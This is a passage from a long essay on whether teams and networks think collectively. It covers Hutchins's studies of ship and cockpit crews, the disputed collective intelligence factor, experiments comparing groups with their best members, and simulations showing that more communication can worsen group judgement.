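| Card on display | The chosen weight and its speeds | The rest of the flight |
| Speech | Each speed as a pilot reads it out | A moment |
| Bugs on the two dials | Speeds for this landing | Until the next crew moves them |
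| The pilots' own memories | Some or all of the speeds | Unknown |

With speed bugs, a pilot looks at whether a needle is close to a marker instead of remembering a number, reading a scale and comparing the two. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs memory aids, as people often do, because the pilot remembers no more than before. He therefore attributes the memory to the cockpit as a whole.

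The pilots also found a use for the dial that its designers had not intended. The bug that marks the target speed has a base about ten knots wide. Pilots are supposed to speak up when the speed is more than five knots off target, and they can tell by whether the needle points at any part of the bug. The engineers had chosen that width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

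When manufacturers later replaced the dial with a moving strip of numbers, they removed the features that pilots had been using in this way, according to Hollan and colleagues. The Boeing 737-700 then restored the old dial as a picture on a digital screen. This suggests that the dial had served a purpose nobody had documented. Comparing pilots' errors with the strip and with the dial would provide stronger evidence.

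The cockpit is a clear case of memory held mostly outside anyone's head, but that memory contains only a handful of numbers. A pilot flying alone can use the same speed bugs. A second person helps by checking the settings and watching the speed while the first watches the runway.

### Mistakes that stay on the bridge

Checking was important on the ships too. Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high error rates. The errors rarely affected the positions the teams finally reported, because team members caught and corrected nearly all of them.

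Part of the reason is geometrical. Any two bearing lines that cross give a position, even if a bearing is wrong. With three lines, a wrong bearing usually makes the triangle they form bigger, so the plotter sees that something is wrong just by drawing them.

Sailors' careers helped as well. A new sailor began by taking bearings and later moved on to recording and plotting them, so sailors moved through the jobs in the same order as the information did. The person who received a bad number had therefore usually done the job that produced it, and had a good idea of what might have gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned it this way.

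One of their examples concerns a ship directly west of its harbour at noon. Someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked off that distance from the harbour. A more experienced sailor, who was watching, pointed out that a ship that had to be back by four could not keep going west until it reached that mark. If the harbour is *d* hours away, the ship can go on for *t* hours and then needs *d* + *t* hours to return, so

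*t* + (*d* + *t*) = 4, which gives *t* = (4 − *d*)/2.

A ship one hour out can go on for an hour and a half. The novice had apparently started with a more familiar problem, how far the ship was from a given place, which the onlooker could see from the marks on the chart. If the novice had done the sum silently and announced a distance, the error would have been much harder to explain and perhaps to notice.

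These checks depended on people seeing or overhearing each other's work, which also distracted them. But separating them caused problems too. A bearing taker could treat a bearing as a string of three digits and report a direction that made no sense, because only the plotter had to think about where it pointed. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving the bearing takers a display of the full circle of directions to help them notice such mistakes, but they warn that thinking about the expected answer might influence what the bearing takers read off the scale. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the others and did none of the calculations. This left one fewer skilled person to do the calculations, but gave the team someone with time to notice mistakes.

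All the teams in the study did their job satisfactorily, so the study is better evidence of how a good team catches errors than of how often teams catch them. Ships' crews can also stop cross-checking. In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after its officers had relied for more than a day on an automated system that was giving the wrong position. *On Your Watch*, a study of automation on ships' bridges, retraces the voyage to explain why the officers' failure to cross-check, which baffles outsiders, was less strange from their point of view. The Palau's plotter had to build each position from three separate readings, which formed a triangle that could reveal an error, but an officer who receives a finished position doesn't get that check.

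### Whether the team itself thinks

Many philosophers accept most of what Hutchins observed but deny that the team itself thinks. They would say the bridge contains several people who think and a good system for passing results between them.

Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* sets out several versions of this objection. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa say that Hutchins has a theory of naturally occurring computation rather than of cognition, because cognitive processes happen, as a matter of fact, only in brains. Robert Rupert allows that a ship's team may compute in some sense, but thinks that calling it a cognitive system adds nothing to the explanation. The pencil lines on the chart are conventional signs that may prompt thoughts in the sailors who read them, but they are not themselves anyone's thoughts. On Rupert's alternative account, thinking happens inside heads and depends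 very heavily on people's tools and surroundings.

Part of Rupert's argument is an appeal to Occam's razor. If the sailors' thoughts and messages already explain how the position got onto the chart, adding a group mind explains nothing further. *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (Rupert, 2011) weighs this appeal against two arguments for group minds. One starts from the effects that groups have without any member intending them, and the new division of labour on the Palau would be an example. The other starts from similarities between how groups and individual minds function. Rupert concludes that much depends on what makes a process cognitive, and finds no proposal that settles this. In later work, Rupert says that the best account of human cognition he knows of would allow a thinker to be decentralised, which removes one possible barrier to group minds.

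Ronald Giere takes a position in between. He counts the team and its instruments as a cognitive system because they produce knowledge, but he places the knowledge itself in the plotter's head, and perhaps one or two others. In his view, only the people know things or act as agents. *Science as socially distributed cognition* calls this the more cautious way to understand Hutchins's project.

Defenders of group cognition try to avoid the argument about what marks a process as cognitive. In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) consider particular abilities, such as remembering and solving problems, and argue from studies of groups that some of these belong to groups as properly as to individuals. Bryce Huebner stresses that a person's mind is itself made of specialised parts that pass each other limited messages. It is hard to see why that kind of structure would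 rule out a group mind but not an individual one.

*Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, a reply to Theiner and colleagues, argues that when people say a group solved a problem, they need only mean that several agents brought the solution about, even if none of them could have done it alone. Similarly, four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, without the group being a fifth carrier. This seems right about how people talk, but it leaves open whether some groups also think as groups.

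Blomberg also raises a difficulty about bandwidth. Hutchins draws the boundary of a cognitive system where dense interaction gives way to sparse interaction. So little passes along the Palau's phone line that, by this test, the bearing takers fall outside the system that contains the plotter. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the whole team is one mind. But the team still fixed the ship's position, so slow links may be a good reason to deny that a group is a single thinker without being a reason to deny that it can do the work.

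Blomberg suggests looking for information that the system uses but no member holds. The damp-wall example would pass this test, because the odds on each cause exist only as proportions of a population and nobody in it knows them. The Palau's position would fail, because the plotter can read it off the chart.

The dispute over whether cognition extends beyond people's heads matters very little for what a network can do. Adams and Aizawa can grant that the team computes, and Giere grants that it produces knowledge. Anyone who agrees with them can change the first premise of the case for dangerous networks from cognition spreading over slow channels to computation spreading over them, without affecting the next two premises. A company that built a terrible weapon would be just as dangerous if all the thinking had happened in its employees' heads. The dispute could matter more for whether a network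 has goals of its own, because it is partly about what makes something an agent.

### What one navigator can do alone

The Palau is a counterexample to the strongest form of the bandwidth claim, that no thinking can spread over slow channels, unless thinking is defined to exclude everything that happens between people. Sharing more information would not necessarily have helped the crew either, since more communication was not always better in Hutchins's computer simulations of groups.

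The ship is much weaker evidence that a team can do what no individual can. As Seifert and Hutchins point out, one person navigates alone for most of a voyage. A team does the work when the ship enters or leaves port, or has little room to manoeuvre, because no individual may be able to keep up with it then. *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, says that a civilian navigator must often take and plot bearings without help, and has to skip steps that a military team would carry out. One person can even navigate without a chart. Traditional Micronesian navigators judge their progress by how nearby islands shift against the paths of the sun and stars, and they imagine an island where there is no suitable one.

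A skilled navigator could find the Palau's position alone, given more time. The team could do it every three minutes in a busy harbour and catch its mistakes as it went. This speed and reliability can make the difference between docking and running aground, but the task is still one that a single person can do, and the team's advantage isn't superhuman.

The task also divides unusually well, and navigators have had centuries to work out how to divide it. A critic could say that a team following a procedure tells us little about how groups handle new problems, except on the one occasion when the gyrocompass failed. Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, expected this objection and answered that historians of science similarly trace great discoveries to whole communities and their instruments rather than to isolated geniuses. But a discovery can depend on a whole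 community and still need one exceptional person in it. Testing whether a group can do better than its ablest member requires giving both the same problem.

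## What experiments show about the intelligence of groups

For more than eighty years, psychologists have compared how groups and individuals do on the same problems, with conflicting results. The best-known recent work on group intelligence instead compares groups with each other, to find out whether some are generally more intelligent than others, as some people seem to be.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, and IQ tests measure what those results have in common. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in 192 groups of two to five people, 699 people in all.

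### One factor for many tasks

In the first of two experiments, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They thought up uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, made joint moral judgements, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed out a difficult text. Each group then played draughts against a computer. Each member had also taken an intelligence test alone.

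Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Puzzles and typing had the strongest correlation, at 0.50. Brainstorming and moral judgement had one of the weakest, at 0.12.

Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced correlations like these. The first factor accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible, and each later factor does the same with what remains. Here the first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups and the second for 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent. Woolley and colleagues named the first factor for groups c, for collective intelligence.

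The 43 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. If every pair among *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

A single factor would account for 20 per cent of the variation in scores on five tasks with nothing in common, and 42 per cent if every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.28. The c factor's percentage is therefore largely another way of stating the average correlation. Woolley and colleagues also estimated how large a factor random data might produce. By that test, a factor had to account for about 28 per cent of the variation to be worth keeping, and the c factor was comfortably above that. When they counted only the variation that tasks share, its share fell to 31 per cent.

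The second experiment, with 152 groups, gave a first factor of 44 per cent. Its final task was an architectural design problem. In both experiments, a group's c score predicted its result on the final task better than its members' intelligence did. Across the two experiments, c had these correlations with other things the researchers measured:

| Measure | Correlation with c | Share of variation in c |
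|---|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 | 2% |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 | 4% |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | 5% |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 7% |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 17% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Social sensitivity here means a score on a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word for what the person is feeling. The women in the study scored higher on it than the men, which seems to explain most of the link between c and the proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of the groups, whose members wore badges that recorded who was talking. The groups' unity, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

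The result became famous because it seemed to show that a clever group doesn't need especially clever people. If so, it would also strengthen the case for dangerous networks, because a group's ability would depend more on how its members work together than on who they are. But even the largest correlation in the table explains less than a fifth of the variation, and other differences between groups may partly determine how evenly members take turns. For example, turns will be uneven if one member knows far more than the others about every task or has stopped trying.

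### The dispute over members' IQ

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to replicate the finding in three studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), they report that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The proportion of women and the sharing of turns had no significant effect.

Chance can't explain the gap between 2 per cent and 80 per cent. With 192 groups, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.29, which would still account for only 8 per cent of the variation. The choice of tasks probably explains some of the gap. Woolley and colleagues included shopping and typing, while Bates and Gupta used tests such as filling in missing letters, which draw heavily on what IQ tests measure. Members with high IQs would be expected to help a group more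 on tests of that kind.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the groups in Woolley's first experiment also solved IQ-style puzzles. Their scores on those puzzles had a correlation of only 0.19 with their members' average intelligence, and 0.33 with the intelligence of their highest-scoring member. Forty groups are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a result of 0.19 would be extremely unlikely if the true correlation were near 0.9, as the 80 per cent figure implies.

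In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six sets of data and concluded that a general factor explains little of how groups perform on many of the tasks. They also suggested that differences in members' effort and ability might have inflated the correlations between tasks. A group that makes little effort will do badly at every task, from brainstorming to typing, and a few such groups in a sample are enough to make unrelated tasks look related.

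Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence on how closely c is related to each task. They also said that the data did not support the explanation based on effort and ability, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

The most awkward finding for c is that success in reproducing it has varied with who ran the study. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 14 studies with 1,359 groups in 19 samples. All attempts by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while all attempts by other researchers, who produced seven of the samples, failed at least partly. This could reflect skill in running a delicate experiment, or choices in design and analysis that happen to favour c. Neither would be dishonest, but if c is a general property of groups, other researchers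 should be able to find it too.

Rowe and colleagues then compared how well c and IQ predict a group's performance on a separate task. The average correlation for c was 0.26, across 857 groups. For members' average IQ it was 0.06, across 366 groups, but about 0.28 in three older reviews of a much wider literature. So c predicts about as well as IQ usually does, and it appeared to predict better here because IQ predicted unusually badly in a few studies. Only about a fifth of the studies had enough groups to reliably detect correlations of this size.

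*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for c from 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by its members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. The sample is large, but Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it does little to answer the complaint about independence. Its ranking of skill ahead of make-up is also somewhat closer to the critics' view.

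In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later analyzed a data set with the same totals. They found that three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning, explain the results better than the alternatives they tried. Their model is hierarchical, with a general factor above the three. It fits especially well for established groups, whose members have had time to learn who knows what.

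Other studies divide group intelligence differently. In *High-performing teams*, a study of 85 students, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) preferred two factors, one for reasoning about new problems and one for acquired knowledge. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several more disagreements, including an experiment in which Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Text is one of the main channels in a hybrid network. If the result holds, an insurer's claims team might do excellent work on one kind of problem, but that wouldn't predict how well it would do on the next.

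Groups that do well on some tasks probably tend to do somewhat better on similar ones. It is unclear how much of this comes from the members' own ability, but the claim that their IQ hardly matters now looks doubtful.

### Why a clever group may be worse than its best member

Even if Woolley were right on every disputed point, that would not show that groups surpass their best members, because c only measures how groups perform relative to each other.

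If three groups score 50, 60 and 70 on puzzles and 40, 50 and 60 on typing, the group that is best at one task is best at the other, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between their scores. Each group might still do worse than its best member would alone. If every group's best member would have scored 20 points higher than the group on both tasks, the factor analysis would be the same, because shifting all the scores on a task by the same amount doesn't change the correlations. An IQ score has the same limitation, since it measures how someone compares with other people and not how they would do against a calculator.

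Woolley's second experiment came close to directly comparing groups with individuals. Sixty-three people did the architectural task alone, and their intelligence predicted their results. But the researchers used these people to show that intelligence matters more for someone working alone than for a group, not to test whether the groups produced better designs.

*Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, treats research on c and research on synergy as separate streams. Group synergy is performance beyond that of a stated comparison. Researchers usually start with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately. The real group shows weak synergy if it does better than a randomly chosen member of the nominal group, and strong synergy if it does better than the best member.

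The standard matters a great deal. Suppose each of three people has a 40 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, and that their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them solves it alone is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

A group of three might solve a puzzle 70 per cent of the time, far more often than one person working alone, and still have been hindered by discussion. This happens when three people working separately would produce at least one correct answer more than 70 per cent of the time, and someone able to recognise it could pick it out.

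Blanchard and colleagues' data on 105 pairs of students show how much a group's performance depends on recognising the right answer. The students answered most questions alone and then again with a partner. One test had problems like this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? (Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five.) Another test asked about Australian geography, with two options for each question. If partners had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, the pairs would on average have scored the same as their members did alone.

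| Test | Average score alone | Average score in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like the bat and ball | 48% | 70% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% |

On the arithmetic problems, the pairs did much better than coin-tossing would have. A student who has seen that the answer is five cents can prove it in one sentence, which isn't possible for a question like which of two states has more people. A second look at the question may also have helped, particularly with problems designed to catch people who answer too fast. Both comparisons are with the average member, so they show weak synergy at most.

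### Assigning students to rooms

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups do relatively better as a task becomes more complex, using a task that they could make more complex while keeping everything else the same. Earlier experiments could rarely isolate the effect of complexity, because a harder task was usually also a different kind of task.

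Participants had to put students into rooms. Each room was worth a certain number of points to each student, and the aim was to get the highest total while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Ignoring the rules, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to fill the rooms in the simple version and 8¹⁸, or about 18 million billion, in the complex one. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best solution.

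In the experiment, 1,200 people first worked alone on five of these problems, which measured each person's skill. Of those who came back for five new problems, 591 worked in groups of three and 237 worked alone, with ten minutes per problem. Group members could move different students at the same time and talked by text chat.

The researchers formed nominal groups of three from the people who had worked alone. They compared each real group with a random member of a nominal group, and with the members who had scored highest, finished fastest and been most efficient in the first round. Efficiency was the score, as a share of the maximum, divided by the time taken. Choosing the best member by earlier results is realistic because a manager has to decide whom to ask before seeing the answer.

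The groups' solutions were better than those of a randomly chosen member, the fastest member and the most efficient member, but slightly worse than those of the highest-scoring member. This last difference was about a twelfth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. It held across the range of complexity, so groups had no advantage in quality over their best member even on harder problems.

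The groups were slower than the fastest individuals on simple problems but just as fast on the most complex ones, where they were also more efficient than even the most efficient individual.

This is strong synergy, but of a limited kind. Nearly everyone scored between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum, while times ranged from one minute to ten, so efficiency depended mostly on speed. The efficiency measure also ignored labour, counting five minutes of work by three people as five minutes rather than fifteen. This may suit a company that needs an answer quickly, but the group was much less efficient per paid hour than one good person.

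The researchers had a record of every move, so they could see how groups and individuals spent their time. Groups produced their first solution sooner than individuals did, and on the most complex problem they also reached their best solution sooner than the fastest people working alone. But groups then lost time because they kept trying alternatives after finding their best solution and took longer to agree that they were finished. These losses were about the same at every level of complexity, whereas the time saved in finding a good solution grew with complexity. The losses were larger than the savings on simple problems and smaller on complex ones.

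It is still rather puzzling that the groups didn't find better solutions, since they tried more arrangements than individuals did, faster and over a wider range. Clumsy organisation is part of the explanation. Groups failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals. A button for saving the best plan so far would fix that. But even the best solutions that groups found were no better than those of the top individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the best individuals may have understood the problem better, which let them reject bad moves without trying them.

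That would fit the weaker form of the bandwidth claim, that some work has to happen inside one head. But the groups matched the fastest individuals on problems with many interacting parts, even though they had only text chat and a shared plan to work on. Slow channels did not stop them from dividing the work, though they may have made it harder to share an understanding of the whole problem.

### Twenty tasks instead of one

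A result about student rooms might not apply to other tasks. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026), including Almaatouq, therefore ran 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, with 1,231 people who worked alone or in groups of three or six. Counting each group size separately, this gave 120 comparisons between groups and individuals.

Groups beat a random member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 19 of 20 tasks and 93 per cent of conditions. They beat the best member in only five tasks and 26 per cent of conditions. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best member to 60 per cent better.

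Whether complexity helped groups depended on the task. In room assignment, groups' advantage over an average person grew with complexity, as in the earlier experiment. But in Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, groups did relatively worse as the game became more complex.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer to the task was correct. Groups did badly at moral dilemmas but well at unscrambling words, because everyone can see that an answer is right once someone has found it. Groups also had an advantage on creative tasks, but mainly when the results were easy to check. They beat their best members at making words out of letters but not at writing advertisements, where members could argue indefinitely about whether a slogan was good. Being able to divide a task into separate parts also helped groups, though less than having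 a checkable answer.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Hu says managers often make the mistake of concentrating on getting brilliant people into a room without looking at whether the task suits them. The same finding suggests that networks will do worse at setting strategy or judging what is worth doing than at work that is hard to do but easy to check, like the analysis in the chess game against Kasparov.

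A group can outperform its best member even if its members gain nothing from working together. In one task, people thought of ways to sort foods into categories, and groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three equally good people working separately could have produced up to three times as many ideas as one of them, if none of their ideas overlapped. Earlier brainstorming studies found that interacting groups come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, even after duplicates are removed. For tasks like this, a large network's advantage may come only from having many members.

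### From six people to thousands

These experiments are better evidence about the teams inside a network than about the network as a whole, because their groups had only two to six members. In a group that small, everyone can follow everything the others say. That isn't possible in a company of four hundred people, where most of the work passes through small teams with a few links between them.

They also leave out much of what makes large organisations powerful. Room assignment needs no special training, which is why the researchers could recruit people online, and one person has to be able to do it alone, or there would be no individual score to compare with the group's. No one could run a similar test on designing an airliner, because the best engineer working alone would never finish, and a group would beat its best member almost automatically. So the finding that groups rarely beat their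 best member comes from tasks that one person can complete, and it probably understates what organisations can do with long, divisible jobs that need many kinds of expertise.

When work can't be divided, a larger group has a harder time outperforming its best member. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the highest IQ among three randomly chosen people is about 113. Among six it is about 119, and among a thousand nearly 149. A thousand people discussing one indivisible problem would therefore have to do better than someone with an IQ near 149, whereas Almaatouq's groups only had to beat the best of three people. To use that person's ability, the thousand would have to identify them and listen to them.

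Voting can sometimes get round this. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michal Kosinski's team took people's separate answers to a standard set of visual puzzles and combined them into imaginary groups of up to 20. Each group's answer was the one its members had chosen most often. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. If IQs in the sample varied by the usual amount, the best of 12 such people would have an IQ of about 146. So the vote did roughly as well as the best member would have done, but no better, and nobody needed to know who that member was. Voting works only if right answers attract more votes than any particular wrong one.

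Much larger crowds can estimate a number well. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019) recalls the statistician Francis Galton's account of about eight hundred people who competed to guess the weight of an ox at a county fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within one per cent of the true weight. The crowd was the size of a company, but its members guessed separately, so the result doesn't show whether eight hundred people could plan or design something together.

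The reason such crowds succeed also limits them. Suppose each guess contains an error *b* that everyone shares and an independent error of typical size *s*. The typical error of the average of *n* guesses is then

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

If *s* is 80 pounds and the guesses share no error, the average of 800 guesses will typically be less than three pounds out. If a shared error adds 30 pounds to every guess, the average will be about 30 pounds too high, and a million more guesses would barely change that. People who work together read each other's reports and hear the same confident colleagues, so they are likely to share more errors than strangers at a fair.

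## When less communication makes a group think better

More communication often fails to improve a group's estimate of a number, although the bandwidth claim assumes that people think better together the more they can tell each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* cites experiments by Jan Lorenz and others in which people saw each other's estimates. Their opinions moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error grew.

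Hutchins took a similar view of how groups interpret evidence. *Cognition in the Wild*, his book about the Palau, also describes computer simulations of a group whose members all try to interpret the same situation.

### Hutchins's simulated groups

Each member of the simulated group is itself a small network of hypotheses. Suppose an officer sees the lights of another ship at night. "It is coming towards us" fits with "we are looking at its bow", so a positive link joins the two and each makes the other more active. "It is going our way" conflicts with both, so negative links join it to them and each side suppresses the other. The simulation then runs like this:

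1. Evidence activates some of a member's hypotheses.
2. Each hypothesis passes activation along its links, which strengthens the hypotheses that fit with it and weakens those that conflict.
3. Members who communicate also pass activation to the same hypotheses in each other's networks. The strength of this influence is their persuasiveness.
4. The process repeats until each member settles on a set of hypotheses that fit together, which is its interpretation.

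A member that has nearly settled on an interpretation is hard to move, because its active hypotheses suppress the ones that new evidence would support. This is a form of confirmation bias, and it affects even a member working alone. But members with different links, evidence or starting states may settle on different interpretations, so together they can cover more possibilities than one member would.

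Communication reduces that variety. When Hutchins repeatedly restarted the group, increasing persuasiveness each time, the members rushed in clusters to one interpretation or another and then barely responded to further evidence. Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* that the members were under pressure to agree with each other as well as with the evidence. Groups that could communicate from the start usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated members did.

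Hutchins says only that a real group might communicate richly enough for this to happen, and offers one suggestive human example. Robert Buckhout asked groups of people who had witnessed the same crime to describe a suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more wrong details, some of them stereotypes.

Cutting off communication entirely doesn't work either. If members never compare their interpretations, Hutchins writes, the wider search "might as well have never happened". He mentions a collision at sea in which someone aboard had understood the situation correctly, but the interpretation never reached the person in command. The World's chess team lost a drawn position in a similar way, when Krush never considered Bacrot's better move. One arrangement in the simulations avoids both problems. A single member with authority hears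 all the others, who do not hear each other. That member follows the overall weight of their views and can change its mind as they change theirs.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi says in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of the book, that these models "really do nothing for the argument". That is fair for the Palau, since Hutchins could watch the crew directly. But a simulation is enough to show that more communication need not help. It can also do things that no experiment can. Zollman (2025) points out in *Networks* that researchers can't ask people to switch off their confirmation bias to see how a group would do without it. A simulation can't show, though, how often real groups suffer from the problem.

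### A cat or a bird

Later simulations varied how often members communicated, when they did so and who was linked to whom. Smart, Sycara and Klapiscak describe the model behind these simulations in *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Collective Sensemaking*. They adapted it from a model of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Each belief has a positive and a negative side that compete, so a simulated agent can be torn about it. The strength of a link between agents represents trust, and crossed links represent misunderstanding.

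Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, gave four agents weak and conflicting evidence about an unknown animal. Taken together, the evidence favoured a cat, but all four agents initially expected a bird. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 20 cycles each for every condition. In the version below, agents told each other which animal they believed it was but didn't share the evidence. The numbers are average beliefs at the end, with positive values for beliefs the agents held and negative values for those they rejected.

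| Agent | Evidence received | Communicating every fourth cycle | Communicating every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fur 0.3, meowing 0.2 | Cat 0.61, bird −0.11 | Cat −0.32, bird 0.82 |
| B | Fur 0.3, meowing 0.2 | Cat 0.43, bird 0.07 | Cat −0.35, bird 0.85 |
| C | Fur 0.5, meowing 0.2, feathers 0.2 | Cat 0.13, bird 0.37 | Cat −0.44, bird 0.94 |
| D | Feathers 0.5 | Cat −0.50, bird 1.00 | Cat −0.50, bird 1.00 |

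With constant communication, all four agents confidently and wrongly concluded that the animal was a bird. With less communication, they split two against two, and one pair still had the right answer.

The timing of communication mattered even when the amount stayed the same. In simulations of 30 cycles, agents that communicated only during the first five cycles soon agreed on a bird. Agents that communicated only during cycles 16 to 20 ended up much as if they had never communicated, so A and B still believed in the cat.

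A rough tally of the starting values suggests that the bird wins because agents that pool their views count the same initial expectation four times. Across the four agents, the evidence adds up to 1.7 for a cat and 0.7 for a bird. Each agent also starts with an expectation of 0.5 in favour of a bird. If the group counted that expectation once, the cat would win by 1.7 to 1.2. Counting it four times makes the bird win by 2.7 to 1.7. Smart and Shadbolt also suspect the initial expectations, though they note that the bird won even when agents passed on only beliefs about features such as fur and feathers. That result doesn't rule out the explanation, because an agent that expects a bird also comes to believe more strongly that the animal has feathers.

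More links can help when agents don't start with a shared expectation. Smart's *Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model* tested 20 agents with no initial expectations. Five received strong evidence for a cat (0.5 each) and fifteen received weak evidence for a bird (0.1 each), so the total evidence favoured the cat by 2.5 to 1.5. On average, the agents favoured the cat when every agent was linked to every other (190 links), but favoured the bird when there were only 26 links or none. When the five agents' evidence was as weak as everyone else's, full linking strengthened the majority's belief in a bird. Smart's *A Computational Model of Collective Sensemaking* reports a similar test with ten agents, four of which had clear evidence for a cat. Again, the fully linked group favoured the cat most strongly.

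In all these cases, the fully linked group went with the larger total. That is a good policy if the members have separate evidence, but a bad one if they are repeating the same prejudice to each other.

How well a group thinks also depends on how readily its members believe each other. In *Collective Cognition*, Smart, Huynh and colleagues review simulations by Glinton and others in which a few agents read unreliable sensors and the rest rely on their neighbours. An agent announces its belief once it is sure enough, say 80 per cent. If it starts undecided and thinks each neighbour is right 85 per cent of the time, one neighbour is enough to convince it. If it thinks each is right only 60 per cent of the time, it needs four neighbours to agree, which raise its confidence to 60, 69, 77 and then 84 per cent. Beliefs don't spread when agents trust each other too little, but when they trust each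 other too much, large waves of belief often sweep through the group, and a false sensor reading can start one.

A follow-up added agents that represented humans. The other agents trusted them more, but the human agents updated their beliefs less often. A few human agents helped beliefs spread, while a larger number slowed their spread. This is one of the few models here that resembles a hybrid network, though it measures how far beliefs spread and not whether they are true.

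### Smooth and rugged problems

These groups had to choose between two readings of the evidence, but many groups have to search for a good solution among a huge number of possible ones. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) reviews research on crowd judgements together with research on problem solving, because the links between people affect both.

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and the point's height represents how good that solution is. A smooth landscape has one peak, so anyone who keeps making small improvements will reach the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks of different heights. Someone can reach a low peak, find that every small change makes things worse, and wrongly conclude that no better solution exists.

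Landscapes become rugged when the effect of one choice depends on the others. Suppose a loaf scores 70 out of 100 if it bakes for 40 minutes at 200 degrees and 90 if it bakes for 20 minutes at 240. Forty minutes at 240 burns it, and 20 minutes at 200 leaves it raw. A baker using the first recipe who changes only the time or only the temperature gets a much worse loaf. To find the better recipe, the baker has to change both at once.

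A group on such a landscape has to divide its effort between looking for new solutions (exploration) and using and refining the best one found so far (exploitation). Good communication favours exploitation, because news of a decent solution reaches everyone quickly and they stop looking elsewhere.

To see how much this could matter, suppose each of ten people, searching alone, has a 20 per cent chance of ending up on the highest peak. If everyone copies the first person to reach any peak, the group's chance is also about 20 per cent. If they split into two groups of five that don't communicate, and each group copies its own first finder, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. If all ten search alone and compare results at the end, it is

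1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

This exaggerates the effect, because real people don't copy everything at once and can sometimes leave a low peak. The effect also depends on comparing solutions at the end. Otherwise, one person would probably have the best solution and the other nine would not know about it.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this trade-off in 2007 with a hundred agents. Each solution consisted of 20 yes/no choices, which allows about a million combinations, and the value of each choice depended on several others. At each step, an agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices at random and kept the change if it helped. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon had the same solution. Moderately connected networks did best over intermediate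 periods.

### Experiments that disagree

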